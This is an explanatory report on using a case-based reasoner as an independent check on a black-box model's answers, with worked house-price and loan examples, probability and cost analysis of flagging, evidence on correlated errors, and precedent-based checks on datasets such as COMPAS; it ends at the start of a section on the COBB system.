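# Using a case-based reasoner to check the answers of a black-box model

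## Case-based reasoners, black-box models and why they are paired

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built systems that do this since the early 1980s, for tasks such as medical diagnosis, legal argument and property valuation. A case is a stored past problem with its known solution, and the case base is the collection of cases. A case-based reasoner is the system that searches the case base and reuses or adapts the solutions it finds. Such a system is attractive because a user can look up the case behind an answer and judge whether it fits.

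Many accurate predictive models do not show users the reasons for their answers. A neural network, for example, computes its output using a great many numerical weights, and reading the weights does not explain why it gave a particular answer. One proposal is to keep the accurate model, run a case-based reasoner on the same problems, and have a person check the cases where the two disagree. Checking takes time, and many of the checked answers will turn out to be right. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how many otherwise missed errors it catches and how much extra checking each one takes.

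### Pricing a house from past sales

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs notices that today's measurements resemble those from one of them, and remembers the mistake he made that time. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, still organise their survey around the four steps.

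House prices are a convenient example because human appraisers already estimate them from similar cases. According to the US patent *Methods and systems for automated property valuation*, an appraiser usually finds recent sales of comparable houses, adjusts their prices for differences from the house in question, and averages the results. A case-based reasoner can carry out the same steps by calculation.

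Take a house of 100 square metres (all figures in this example are invented). In the first step, retrieval, the system scores past sales for their similarity to the house and picks the most similar, say one sale 100 metres away and two 200 metres away.

Reuse turns those sales into a price. The nearest house sold for 270,000 but is 10 square metres smaller, so its price needs a correction, and the case base can supply that too. Leake, in *Cases, Networks and Knowledge*, gives the example of two apartments of different size and price, which together yield a rule for how size affects price. If two such sales differ by 10 square metres and by 30,000, the nearest house counts as a sale at 300,000. The other two houses are the right size already and sold for 340,000 and 320,000. To combine sales, Angrick, Bals and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Real Estate Valuation via Evolutionary Algorithms*,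 take an average weighted by similarity:

$$\text{estimated price} = \frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the price of past sale $i$ and $s_i$ is its similarity to the new house. One simple similarity measure in their work is the inverse square of the distance, so the sale 100 metres away counts four times as much as each sale 200 metres away. The estimate is then (4 × 300,000 + 340,000 + 320,000) / 6 = 310,000.

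The revision step checks the figure of 310,000 against an appraiser's inspection or the actual sale price, either of which can show that it was wrong. The retention step then stores the house in the case base with its confirmed price, for use in the next valuation. Aamodt and Plaza also want the system to keep its failures, with the reason for each, so that it does not repeat them.

All of this depends on the premise that "similar problems have similar solutions" (Gates, Kisby and Leake, 2019, *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*). Whether the premise holds depends on both the world and the chosen measure of similarity. Neighbouring houses of the same size tend to fetch similar prices, but if one sits above a railway tunnel and the measure ignores tunnels, the premise fails for that house and the formula does not detect the failure.

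A person can inspect the answer because it comes from past sales that they can look up. Angrick and colleagues call these sales "witnesses" for the price. A buyer who doubts the 310,000 can visit the three addresses, judge whether the homes are comparable, and redo the calculation. This works only when the list is short. In a large data set, thousands of sales may each contribute a tiny amount to the average, which is one reason Angrick and colleagues limit how many they include.

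Case-based reasoners also have weaknesses. Pradeep and colleagues mention limited generalisation and the constant upkeep that a case base needs. The benefit to users is also partly an assumption. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, remark that researchers have not always tested the method's supposedly natural transparency on actual users.

### Black boxes and single answers

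A black box is a system whose users cannot inspect how it gets from input to output, but they usually have an accuracy figure for it. Suppose that a valuation model comes within five per cent of the eventual sale price for 950 houses out of 1,000. This 95 per cent accuracy helps in choosing between models, but not in deciding which of tomorrow's valuations to send to an appraiser, because the figure is the same for a terraced house with forty near-identical neighbours as for a converted windmill. For this reason, Gates and colleagues reject overall accuracy as a measure of confidence.

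The user needs a number that varies from answer to answer. Following earlier work on case-based reasoning, Gates and colleagues define confidence as a computed degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a particular solution is correct. Case-based reasoners have long produced such numbers. For example, *Financial applications of fuzzy case-based reasoning to residential property valuation* (Bonissone and Cheetham, 1997) presents PROFIT, a prototype house valuer that attaches a confidence value to its estimate.

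Gates and colleagues treat confidence as a technical property of the system and trust as a psychological property of its users, and one can change without the other. A well-presented past case may raise a user's trust in a valuation without changing the computed confidence. One bad experience may lead a user to distrust a system whose confidence scores are excellent.

Pairing also presupposes that the black box is the better predictor. If it isn't, as Gates and colleagues point out, the case-based reasoner should have the main job. It is therefore worth comparing their accuracy before building a paired system. On a large set of Japanese property offers, Angrick and colleagues were surprised to find that deep neural networks only matched standard case-based methods, and that a case-based method with a tuned similarity function did better than both. The networks became much more accurate when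 given information about surrounding prices. Leake reports that a network alone was more accurate on an aerofoil data set with few features, but that on a car data set with many features the most accurate system was a case-based reasoner that used a network to adapt its solutions.

### Three ways to combine the two systems

In some systems, one method supplies input to the other. Keane and Kenny describe pipelines in which a neural network extracts features or feature weights, which a case-based reasoner then uses to make the prediction. Gates and colleagues cite such a system for skin lesions, where an image network supplies the features and the case-based reasoner retrieves a similar lesion. Angrick and colleagues did the reverse, putting neighbourhood prices into their networks. Both arrangements produce only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

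In other systems, the black-box network makes the prediction and the case-based reasoner explains it by finding relevant past cases. Keane and Kenny call this arrangement a twin system. Its designers extract from the network a measure of how much each feature matters, and use it to weight the search for similar cases. Pradeep and colleagues describe the case-based half of a twin as only an explanation module. A good module has high fidelity, meaning that it usually gives the same answer as the black box, even when that answer is wrong.

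The third use is checking. The case-based reasoner solves the problem by itself, and the comparison of the two answers bears on how far to believe the black box. Gates and colleagues built a test system for this purpose, COBB, which turns the comparison into a confidence score. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, leave the comparison to a person, and show bank analysts similar past transactions as evidence on whether a fraud model's prediction deserves belief. (The vocabulary in the literature is loose. Gates and colleagues also speak of "twinning", though their case-based reasoner does not try to reproduce the network's answers.)

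Explaining and checking a black box's answer can both involve showing an old case next to it, but a case-based reasoner needs to imitate the black box to explain its answers and work independently of it to check them. Suppose a network gives far too much weight to sea views and prices a modest house at 400,000. A faithful case-based twin searches with the network's own weights, so it also ranks sea views above everything else and retrieves expensive houses by the sea. These cases illustrate the mistake and seem to support it. If the twin's fidelity is perfect, the two answers never differ, so no error shows up as a conflict. At 97 per cent fidelity, they differ on 3 answers in 100, but those are where the twin failed to imitate the network, and the network may be right.

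This is why Gates and colleagues want an independent view of the problem, a "second opinion". Independence alone is not enough, since a random number generator is fully independent of the model but its disagreements carry no information. The second opinion also has to be competent, meaning that the case base contains cases close enough to the new problem for the premise of similarity to apply. Independence is never complete when developers give both systems the same past data, as Gates and colleagues do. A kind of house that is missing from the records is missing for both systems, so they may have correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong on the same houses more often than chance would produce.

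Some designers run both methods and merge the results. The valuation patent combines three separate estimates into a single price: one from location, one from a neural network built out of fuzzy rules, and one from comparable sales. The merged price may well be more accurate than any of the three estimates, but a user who sees only that price can't use the disagreement between them to check it.

### One answer from start to finish

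If the black box prices the house at 400,000, its answer is 90,000 above the case-based reasoner's 310,000. Comparing answers across many houses requires a solution distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart the two answers are. One way to calculate it is to divide the difference by the full range of prices in the case base. If those prices run from 150,000 to 750,000, the solution distance is 90,000 / 600,000, or 0.15. If the operators have set the threshold at 0.10, the system flags the answer for further checking. If the black box had given 335,000, the distance would have been about 0.04 and the valuation would have gone out without further checking.

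The flag goes to an appraiser, who sees both prices and the three retrieved sales. If these are ordinary houses on the same street and nothing about the new one justifies another 90,000, the appraiser corrects the price. If the new house has a large garden that the similarity measure ignores, the black box was right, and the appraiser needed only a minute with the three sales to recognize a false alarm. Gates and colleagues suggest that the display could also include bracketing cases, which are the most similar case with the same solution and the most similar case with a different one, so that the reviewer can see what separates them. They think flagging only some answers is better than showing a past case with every answer because it directs the user's attention only to problems that are likely to deserve it.

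After the review, the confirmed price can enter the case base as a new case, which completes the cycle of revision and retention. Unflagged answers are neither reviewed nor added to the case base, so if both systems put the house at about 400,000 and both are wrong, the check misses the error.

### Judging a flag

Machine-learning researchers study the same decision, whether a system should give its answer or withhold it, as selective prediction. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, defines the rule using a model $f$, a selection score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. The system returns $f(x)$ when $g(x) \le \tau$ and otherwise abstains, leaving the problem to a human expert or a more resource-intensive procedure. The score usually comes from the model's own behaviour, but a pairing can use solution distance instead.

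Coverage and error rate together describe the result. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts without further checking, and the error rate is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Either figure means little without the other, because a system can push its error rate close to zero by accepting almost nothing.

The table works this through for 1,000 valuations of which 50 are wrong. The figures are again invented.

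| Rule for raising a flag | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 100 answers at random (expected result) | 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 | 90% | 5.0% |
| Solution distance above 0.10 | 100 | 35 | 15 | 65 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Solution distance above 0.05 | 300 | 45 | 5 | 255 | 70% | 0.7% |
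| Every answer | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0% | none accepted |

Neither the number of missed errors nor the number of false alarms is enough to show whether a flagging rule is useful, because flagging every answer misses no errors and flagging none raises no false alarms. Flagging answers at random catches a few errors, but the accepted answers are on average as unreliable as before, and the model simply handles fewer cases. Flags are informative only if they lower the error rate among accepted answers more than flagging the same share of answers at random would.

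How far to lower the threshold then depends on how bad an error is compared with a check. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 in the table means 200 more checks to catch 10 more errors, or 20 checks per error, compared with about three per error for the first 100 checks. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if an error is more than 20 times as bad as a check. Chow's rule, a 1957 result that Rabanser sets out, follows the same logic. It assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and a fixed $c$ to a withheld one. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right carries an average penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should accept it when $p$ is at least $1 - c$. If the penalty for a check is a twentieth of that for an error, the system should accept answers that are at least 95 per cent likely to be right and withhold the rest. Rabanser adds that some errors are worse than others.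 For example, a missed disease is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. The arithmetic also assumes, optimistically, that the reviewer corrects every flagged error and spoils no right answer.

Many classifiers already produce a score for each possible answer, and the simplest form of selective prediction withholds an answer when the highest score is low. Rabanser notes that this requires no extra computation, but that such scores tend to be overconfident on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs. Where such a score exists, a case-based flag has to catch more errors than the score does at equal coverage, or catch different ones. Otherwise, the only reason to maintain a case base is that the retrieved cases help the reviewer.

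## Theory: when a past case is evidence for or against an answer

A case-based reasoner can disagree with a black box because the black box is wrong or because the case-based reasoner is. Operators who know a few error rates can use elementary probability to work out which is more likely, and by how much. Researchers in AI and law use past cases in a stricter way, in which a single old decision can rule out an answer to a new problem. When past decisions contradict each other, as they often do in real records, this approach also gives only a probability, so it is less conclusive than it looks.

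### What a disagreement shows

Let $W$ stand for "the black box is wrong", $R$ for "the black box is right" and $D$ for "the two systems disagree". Bayes' rule gives the odds of an error after a disagreement:

$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid R)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of an error before consulting the case base, which come from the black box's overall accuracy. The second is the likelihood ratio. A disagreement raises the odds of an error if this ratio is above 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1. A disagreement is therefore evidence of an error only if it is more likely when the black box is wrong than when it is right. For example, a reasoner that disagrees with 90 per cent of wrong answers is useless as a check if it also disagrees with 90 per cent of right ones.

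Suppose a black box answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant a loan, with 95 per cent accuracy, and a case-based reasoner answers the same questions with 85 per cent accuracy. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the case-based reasoner is wrong 15 per cent of the time whether the black box is right or wrong.

Of the black box's 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong. The case-based reasoner gets 425 of those questions right, so it disagrees with the black box and flags the errors. On the other 75, both systems give the same wrong answer, so nobody checks it. The case-based reasoner also wrongly disagrees with 1,425 of the black box's 9,500 right answers. In total, it flags 1,850 answers and leaves 8,150 unflagged. Of the unflagged answers, 75 (0.9 per cent) are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of answers without the check.

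Even so, the black box is right on 1,425 of the 1,850 flagged answers, or 77 per cent, so a flag is a reason to check an answer rather than switch to the case-based one. The odds against an error started at 19 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, lowers them only to about 3.4 to 1. An operator who switched at every flag would correct 425 answers but replace 1,425 correct answers with wrong ones, which would reduce overall accuracy to the case-based reasoner's 85 per cent.

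This holds even if the two systems' errors are not independent. When the systems agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the whole difference in their accuracy comes from the disagreements. With only two possible answers, exactly one system is right in each disagreement. The black box has 1,000 more right answers in total, so it must be right in exactly 1,000 more of the disagreements than the case-based reasoner. Switching could still help on an identifiable type of question where the case-based reasoner is more accurate, but not as a general policy.

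The pairing catches fewer of the black box's errors when the case-based reasoner repeats more of them. Suppose that the case-based reasoner keeps its 85 per cent accuracy but repeats 60 per cent of the black box's errors. Then 300 errors pass unnoticed and the pairing catches only 200. The case-based reasoner's other 1,200 errors are false alarms, which brings the total to 1,400 flags, and 3.5 per cent of the unflagged answers are wrong. An operator who watched only the number of flags would see fewer of them and might take this for an improvement. If the case-based reasoner repeated more than about 89 per cent of the errors, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and the answers on which both systems agreed would be less reliable than the average answer.

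| Case-based reasoner | Flags | Errors caught | Errors missed | Black box right on flagged answers | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% accurate, independent errors | 1,850 | 425 | 75 | 77% | 0.9% |
| 85% accurate, repeats 60% of errors | 1,400 | 200 | 300 | 86% | 3.5% |
| 85% accurate, independent, ten possible answers | 1,917 | 492 | 8 | 74% | 0.1% |
| Guesses yes or no at random | 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 95% | 5.0% |

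The third row covers problems with more than two possible answers, where both systems can be wrong and still disagree. If the case-based reasoner's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the two systems give the same wrong answer in only about 8 of the 75 joint errors, and their disagreement flags the other 67 or so. A reviewer who only chooses between the two systems' answers will still get those 67 wrong, because neither answer is right. The false alarms stay at 1,425. The even spread is optimistic, since some wrong answers are more likely than others. For numerical answers such as house prices, a disagreement means a solution distance above the threshold, and the formula is the same.

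A reasoner no better than chance disagrees with half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so flagging the answers it disagrees with is no better than flagging answers at random.

All these accuracy figures are averages, so the same disagreement may be strong evidence about a terraced house and hardly any about a converted windmill. (A theorem about the trust score, a related nearest-neighbour measure, gives conditions under which distances to stored cases do track correctness.)

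### When a review is worth its cost

Let $C$ be the cost of reviewing one answer, $L$ the loss from an error that nobody corrects, and $\pi$ the probability that a flagged answer is wrong. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, then by Chow's rule a review is worth its cost when

$$\pi L > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{1}{\pi}$$

The number $1/\pi$ is how many flagged answers someone has to review to find one error. It is 1,850/425, or about 4.4, if the errors are independent, and 7 if they overlap.

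In the independent example, the flag changes what a bank should do only if the bank regards an error as between 4.4 and about 109 times as bad as a review. The upper limit is the number of reviews it takes to find one error among the unflagged answers (8,150/75). Above that limit the bank should check every answer, and below 4.4 it should check none. When the case-based reasoner repeats 60 per cent of the errors, the range shrinks to between 7 and about 29.

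Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer corrects a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, and a spoiled answer costs as much as any other error, the condition becomes

$$\bigl(\pi r - (1-\pi)s\bigr)L > C$$

$s$ matters more than it first seems to because most flagged answers are right. If errors are independent, a reviewer who corrects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of the right ones raises the break-even ratio only from 4.4 to 5.2. If the same reviewer spoiled more than about 27 per cent of the right answers, the reviews would do net harm even if they cost nothing.

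The savings must also cover the upkeep of the case base. If an error costs ten times as much as a review and the reviewer is perfect, the pairing saves the equivalent of 2,400 reviews per 10,000 answers when errors are independent, but only 600 when they overlap. An organisation that assumes independence could therefore expect a case base to pay for itself and end up losing money on it.

### Why the two systems fail together

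Shared data can correlate the two systems' errors through incorrect records and missing information, as well as by leaving out a whole kind of case. If a clerk entered a defaulted loan as repaid, the black box trains on the mistake and the case-based reasoner can retrieve that loan as a precedent. If nobody recorded whether applicants support relatives abroad, neither system can take it into account. In either situation, a reviewer who treats the systems' agreement as independent confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

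Errors can also coincide without any shared mistake in the data, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of the loan applications are hard. The black box errs on 32 per cent of the hard ones and 2 per cent of the easy ones, and the case-based reasoner errs on 60 per cent and 10 per cent. These rates give the same overall accuracies as before, 95 and 85 per cent. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the two systems now err together on 210 applications instead of 75, so the case-based reasoner repeats 42 per cent of the black box's errors.

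The classic evidence on this comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions that students at two American universities wrote separately. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran a million more tests on every version and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

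Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. Given their failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed all of them too. Another Irvine version failed 260 tests without failing any of the same tests as a Virginia version. Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. For example, to check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The programmers gave surprisingly similar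 answers when the researchers asked which parts of the task were hardest.

Two versions that failed on the same input did not necessarily give the same wrong output, because the experiment counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong. Comparing their outputs directly might therefore have exposed some of the joint failures. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents still disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. A neural network and a case-based reasoner differ more in method than the 27 Pascal programs did, so their errors may well overlap less, but building them separately does not prove that they will fail separately.

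Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Errors are easier to study in a black box that gets one answer in twenty wrong, because a few thousand answers with known outcomes contain a few hundred errors. To calculate the likelihood ratio, operators need only count how often the case-based reasoner disagrees with the black box when the black box is wrong, and how often it disagrees when the black box is right.

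*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made similar measurements for AI, comparing the multiple-choice answers of several hundred language models. On one collection of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another collection, with up to ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

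Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A case-based reasoner that makes the same mistake as a black box accepts the wrong answer for the same reason.

These percentages apply only to questions on which both models are wrong, and how well a check works also depends on how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that covers both factors. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the loan example this is 4 per cent when errors are independent (75 of 1,925) and 18 per cent when the case-based reasoner repeats 60 per cent of the black-box model's errors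 (300 of 1,700).

A test on Colombian law illustrates the difference between merging answers and comparing them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on at least four-fifths of the best model's errors, some other model gave the right answer. Comparing the answers would have exposed those errors as disagreements, although the vote could not identify the right answer. But with 15 models, at least one nearly always disagrees on a hard question, so there would also be many false alarms.

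None of these were case-based reasoners, and the figures can't be used to predict how often one would repeat a neural network's errors. They do suggest that the more accurate case-based reasoner is not necessarily the better checker. In the loan example, a reasoner that is 90 per cent accurate but repeats 60 per cent of the black box's errors would catch 200 of the 500 errors, with 4.5 reviews for each error caught. One that is only 80 per cent accurate but errs independently of the black box would catch 400, with just under six reviews for each, which makes it the better choice if errors are expensive.

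### Precedent as a check

So far, this report has treated a past case as a predictor whose influence depends on its similarity to the new problem. Courts that follow precedent use cases differently. Suppose that youth and earlier offences both indicate higher risk. A court that judged a 30-year-old with five earlier offences to be high risk can then hardly judge a 24-year-old with ten to be low risk, because both differences strengthen the original conclusion. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, "with stronger reason".

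The philosopher John Horty turned this into a formal theory in 2011, and van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, apply it to the records from which machine-learning systems learn. Each relevant factor $d$ has an order, $\preceq_s$, which ranks its values by how strongly they favour an outcome $s$. A new case $F$ is at least as strong for $s$ as a past case $G$ if it is at least as strong on every factor:

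$$G \preceq_s F \quad\text{if and only if}\quad G(d) \preceq_s F(d) \text{ for every factor } d$$

If the case base contains $G$ with outcome $s$, it forces $s$ for $F$. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) calls an outcome allowed if the case base does not force the opposite one.

For a loan, the factors might be income, existing debt and recent missed payments. Higher income, lower debt and fewer missed payments each favour approval.

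| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent A | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1 | Approved |
| Precedent B | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3 | Refused |
| Lopez | 45,000 | 8,000 | 0 | New case |
| Meyer | 28,000 | 25,000 | 4 | New case |
| Khan | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 | New case |

Lopez earns more than the borrower in precedent A, owes less and has missed fewer payments, so A forces approval. If the black box refuses Lopez, its answer contradicts A, and the system flags it. The reviewer can easily judge the comparison, because the borrower in A got the loan with a weaker file on every count. Meyer is worse off in every respect than the applicant in precedent B, who was refused, so B forces a refusal. If the black box refuses Meyer, B supports its answer.

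Khan earns more than the borrower in A but also owes more, so A does not force approval. B does not force a refusal either, because Khan is better off than that applicant on all three factors. The precedent rule therefore allows both answers, and neither would raise a flag. A similarity-based reasoner might well treat the extra income as outweighing the extra 5,000 of debt, but the precedent rule makes no such trade-offs. It therefore needs no weights or distance measure, but it often leaves both answers open.

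*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) states the test in a form that suits a computer. A new decision respects precedent if adding it to a consistent case base leaves the case base consistent. A case base is consistent when it never forces both outcomes for the same facts.

Someone, or perhaps a language model, first has to extract the factors from the file, and someone has to decide which outcome each factor favours. Van Woerkom and colleagues estimate these directions from the data, and suggest that for explaining a black box it might be better to take them from the black box itself. That would be a mistake for checking, because if the black box had somehow learned that debt favours approval, a rule that used its directions would contain the same error and could not contradict it.

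If every precedent is right, every relevant factor is recorded and every factor's direction is correct, a right answer never contradicts a precedent. $P(D\mid R)$ is then zero, so a single contradiction proves that the black box's answer is wrong. Real datasets vary widely in how closely they meet these conditions.

### How consistent real records are

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured consistency as the share of cases in a data set whose recorded outcome contradicts no other case. They also counted landmarks, their term for cases whose outcome no other case forces. These two figures can be used to calculate how the precedent check would perform on the same data, because a right answer contradicts a precedent exactly when the case is inconsistent, and a wrong answer does so exactly when the case is not a landmark. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way, assuming that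 the recorded outcomes are correct and that the black box's errors are spread evenly across the cases.

| Data set and method of finding directions | Cases | Consistent | Landmarks | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), either method | 5,873 | 8.1% | 88 | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| Customers leaving a telephone company, correlation | 7,010 | 59.2% | 1,259 | 40.8% | 82.0% |
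| The same, logistic regression | 7,010 | 95.6% | 6,009 | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| University admission, logistic regression | 500 | 91.2% | 90 | 8.8% | 82.0% |
| Poisonous mushrooms, logistic regression | 8,124 | 100% | 23 | 0% | 99.7% |

The mushroom data come close to the ideal, in which a contradiction proves an error, but they describe hypothetical specimens. The customer and admission data also appear to be largely synthetic. The reoffending data are the only real-world records in the table. They cover people in one Florida county who were assessed with COMPAS, a risk-assessment program widely used in the United States, and the outcome is whether each person reoffended within two years. A black box that predicted every outcome correctly would still contradict a precedent 92 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 98.5/91.9, or about 1.07, so a contradiction is almost no evidence of an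 error.

A few unusual people account for most of the contradictions. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By the a fortiori rule, almost anyone older with a shorter record should not have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. Another is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, and her case conflicts with those of 2,296 people who did not.

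Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that reoffending does not follow precedent, because people do not decide whether to commit a crime based on what similar people did before. To test this, they kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with those of a simple risk rule, and the data became fully consistent. Similarly, precedent may constrain a bank's past approvals and refusals well, because they come from people applying a policy. But repayment depends partly on luck, and a single default by a borrower with an excellent file would contradict thousands of other cases.

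High consistency can also be misleading, as it is in the customer data. Estimating the directions by logistic regression instead of simple correlation raised consistency from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent, which van Woerkom and colleagues take as a sign that regression is the better method. But it also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009. Most cases no longer had a precedent that forced their outcome, so there were far fewer chances for a contradiction. Used as a check, the regression version raises few false alarms but would miss about 86 per cent of the errors.

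Some factors have no fixed direction. In an artificial data set about a welfare benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital, a long journey counts in favour of the claim if the patient is an out-patient and against it if the patient is an in-patient. Consistency was 71 per cent with one method and 48.5 per cent with the other, although a strict logical rule had generated every outcome. When the researchers removed the factors with no fixed direction and shortened the rule to match, consistency rose to 100 per cent. Precedents can therefore contradict each other even when every case was decided correctly.

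### When precedents contradict each other

Suppose the bank's records also include precedent C, where the applicant had an income of 48,000, debts of 7,000 and no missed payments, but a loan officer refused the loan because a payslip looked forged. The payslip is not among the three factors. Lopez earns a little less than this applicant and owes a little more, so C forces a refusal, while A still forces approval. A system that flags every answer that contradicts a precedent will now flag Lopez's case whatever the black box decides, while a system that flags only answers that no precedent supports will not flag it in either case.

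Adding more cases cannot repair this. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that once a case base forces an outcome, the outcome stays forced no matter how many cases are added. An odd case therefore keeps all its influence under the precedent rule until someone removes it or records the missing factor, whereas in a similarity-weighted average it loses influence as ordinary cases accumulate around it.

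Missing factors probably explain a second set of results, from *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), which looked at the program's own risk scores instead of people's later behaviour. A formula produces these scores, so they should be highly consistent, but consistency was between 0 and 14 per cent. The public data lack several of the program's inputs, such as its scale for drug problems, and two people who look alike on the remaining factors may have differed on those. The program also recommends a level of supervision, based mainly on risk scores that are in the data, and these recommendations were 84 per cent consistent.

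That figure rose to 100 per cent when the researchers replaced the raw scores with the ten-point scores derived from them. This should have been impossible, since a coarser scale cannot remove a genuine contradiction. They traced the rise to errors in the data. One person with a raw score of 0.11 had an 8 on the ten-point scale, while another with 0.14 had a 7. As far as they know, nobody had reported the problem before, despite years of research on these records. So a reviewer who follows up a contradiction may find an error in the records rather than in the black box or the precedent. That is useful to know, but it does not correct the answer under review.

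One remedy is to give precedents different weights. Prakken describes a measure by Joeri Peters and colleagues called authoritativeness, which is the share of the cases a precedent should constrain that have the same outcome as the precedent. If 200 past applicants had files at least as strong as the one in A and the bank approved 190 of them, the authoritativeness of A is 95 per cent. A system could then flag an answer only if it contradicts a precedent whose authoritativeness is above some threshold. The young man with 11 offences scores 56 per cent and the older woman 54 per cent. These scores are hardly higher than the shares of people in the data who did not reoffend (49 per cent) and who did (51 per cent). A threshold of 90 per cent would exclude both precedents, but it would also turn the logical check back into a statistical one, with a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors.

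A test at the Dutch driving-licence authority compared precedent with ordinary similarity on actual decisions. The authority did not want machine learning because it considered it neither transparent nor explainable. Prakken reports that a student, Joep Nouwens, used 80 per cent of 15,843 decisions about fitness to drive as precedents, with 123 factors such as eyesight and epileptic attacks, and predicted the rest. Copying the decision in the most similar case was right 92 per cent of the time. The precedent rule needed a default for cases in which precedent allowed both outcomes or forced both. It was right 70 per cent of the time with "fit" as the default and 64 per cent with "unfit". With the most similar case as the default, it was right 91 per cent of the time, so it did not improve on similarity alone. Since either "fit" or "unfit" must be right in every undecided case, these three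 figures imply that precedent failed to settle roughly half to two-thirds of the cases.

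## The COBB experiment: scoring a black box by its distance from a case-based answer

Unlike the precedent rule, similarity comes in degrees, so a system can use it to rank answers from most to least doubtful. An operator who can check only 50 of tomorrow's 1,000 valuations needs this ranking to choose which 50.

COBB (Case-based cOnfidence for Black Box), a test system by Gates and colleagues, ranks a neural network's answers by their distance from a case-based reasoner's answers. It appears to be the most direct published test of pairing a case-based reasoner with a black-box model.

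### Four ingredients

COBB scores the black box's answer using four numbers, each between 0 and 1.

Solution distance is the gap between the black box's answer and the case-based answer. Confidence in the case-based answer is included because some case-based answers deserve more weight than others. A disagreement should count for more if the reasoner found ten near-identical houses on the same street than if its closest match was a farmhouse thirty kilometres away.

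The third number is the competence of the case base, meaning the range of problems it can solve. Gates and colleagues follow a model by Smyth and McKenna, in which competence depends on how many cases there are, how they are distributed, and how well the system retrieves and adapts them. A simplified version would hide each of 1,000 past sales in turn, price it from the closest remaining sale, and count how often the result is close enough to the true price. If this happens 600 times, competence is 0.6. The argument for including competence is that records too sparse for the case-based reasoner may also have been too sparse to train the network.

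The last number is the black box's overall accuracy on known cases. Solution distance and case-based confidence vary by problem, while competence and accuracy are the same for every problem because they describe whole systems.

### From retrieved cases to a confidence value

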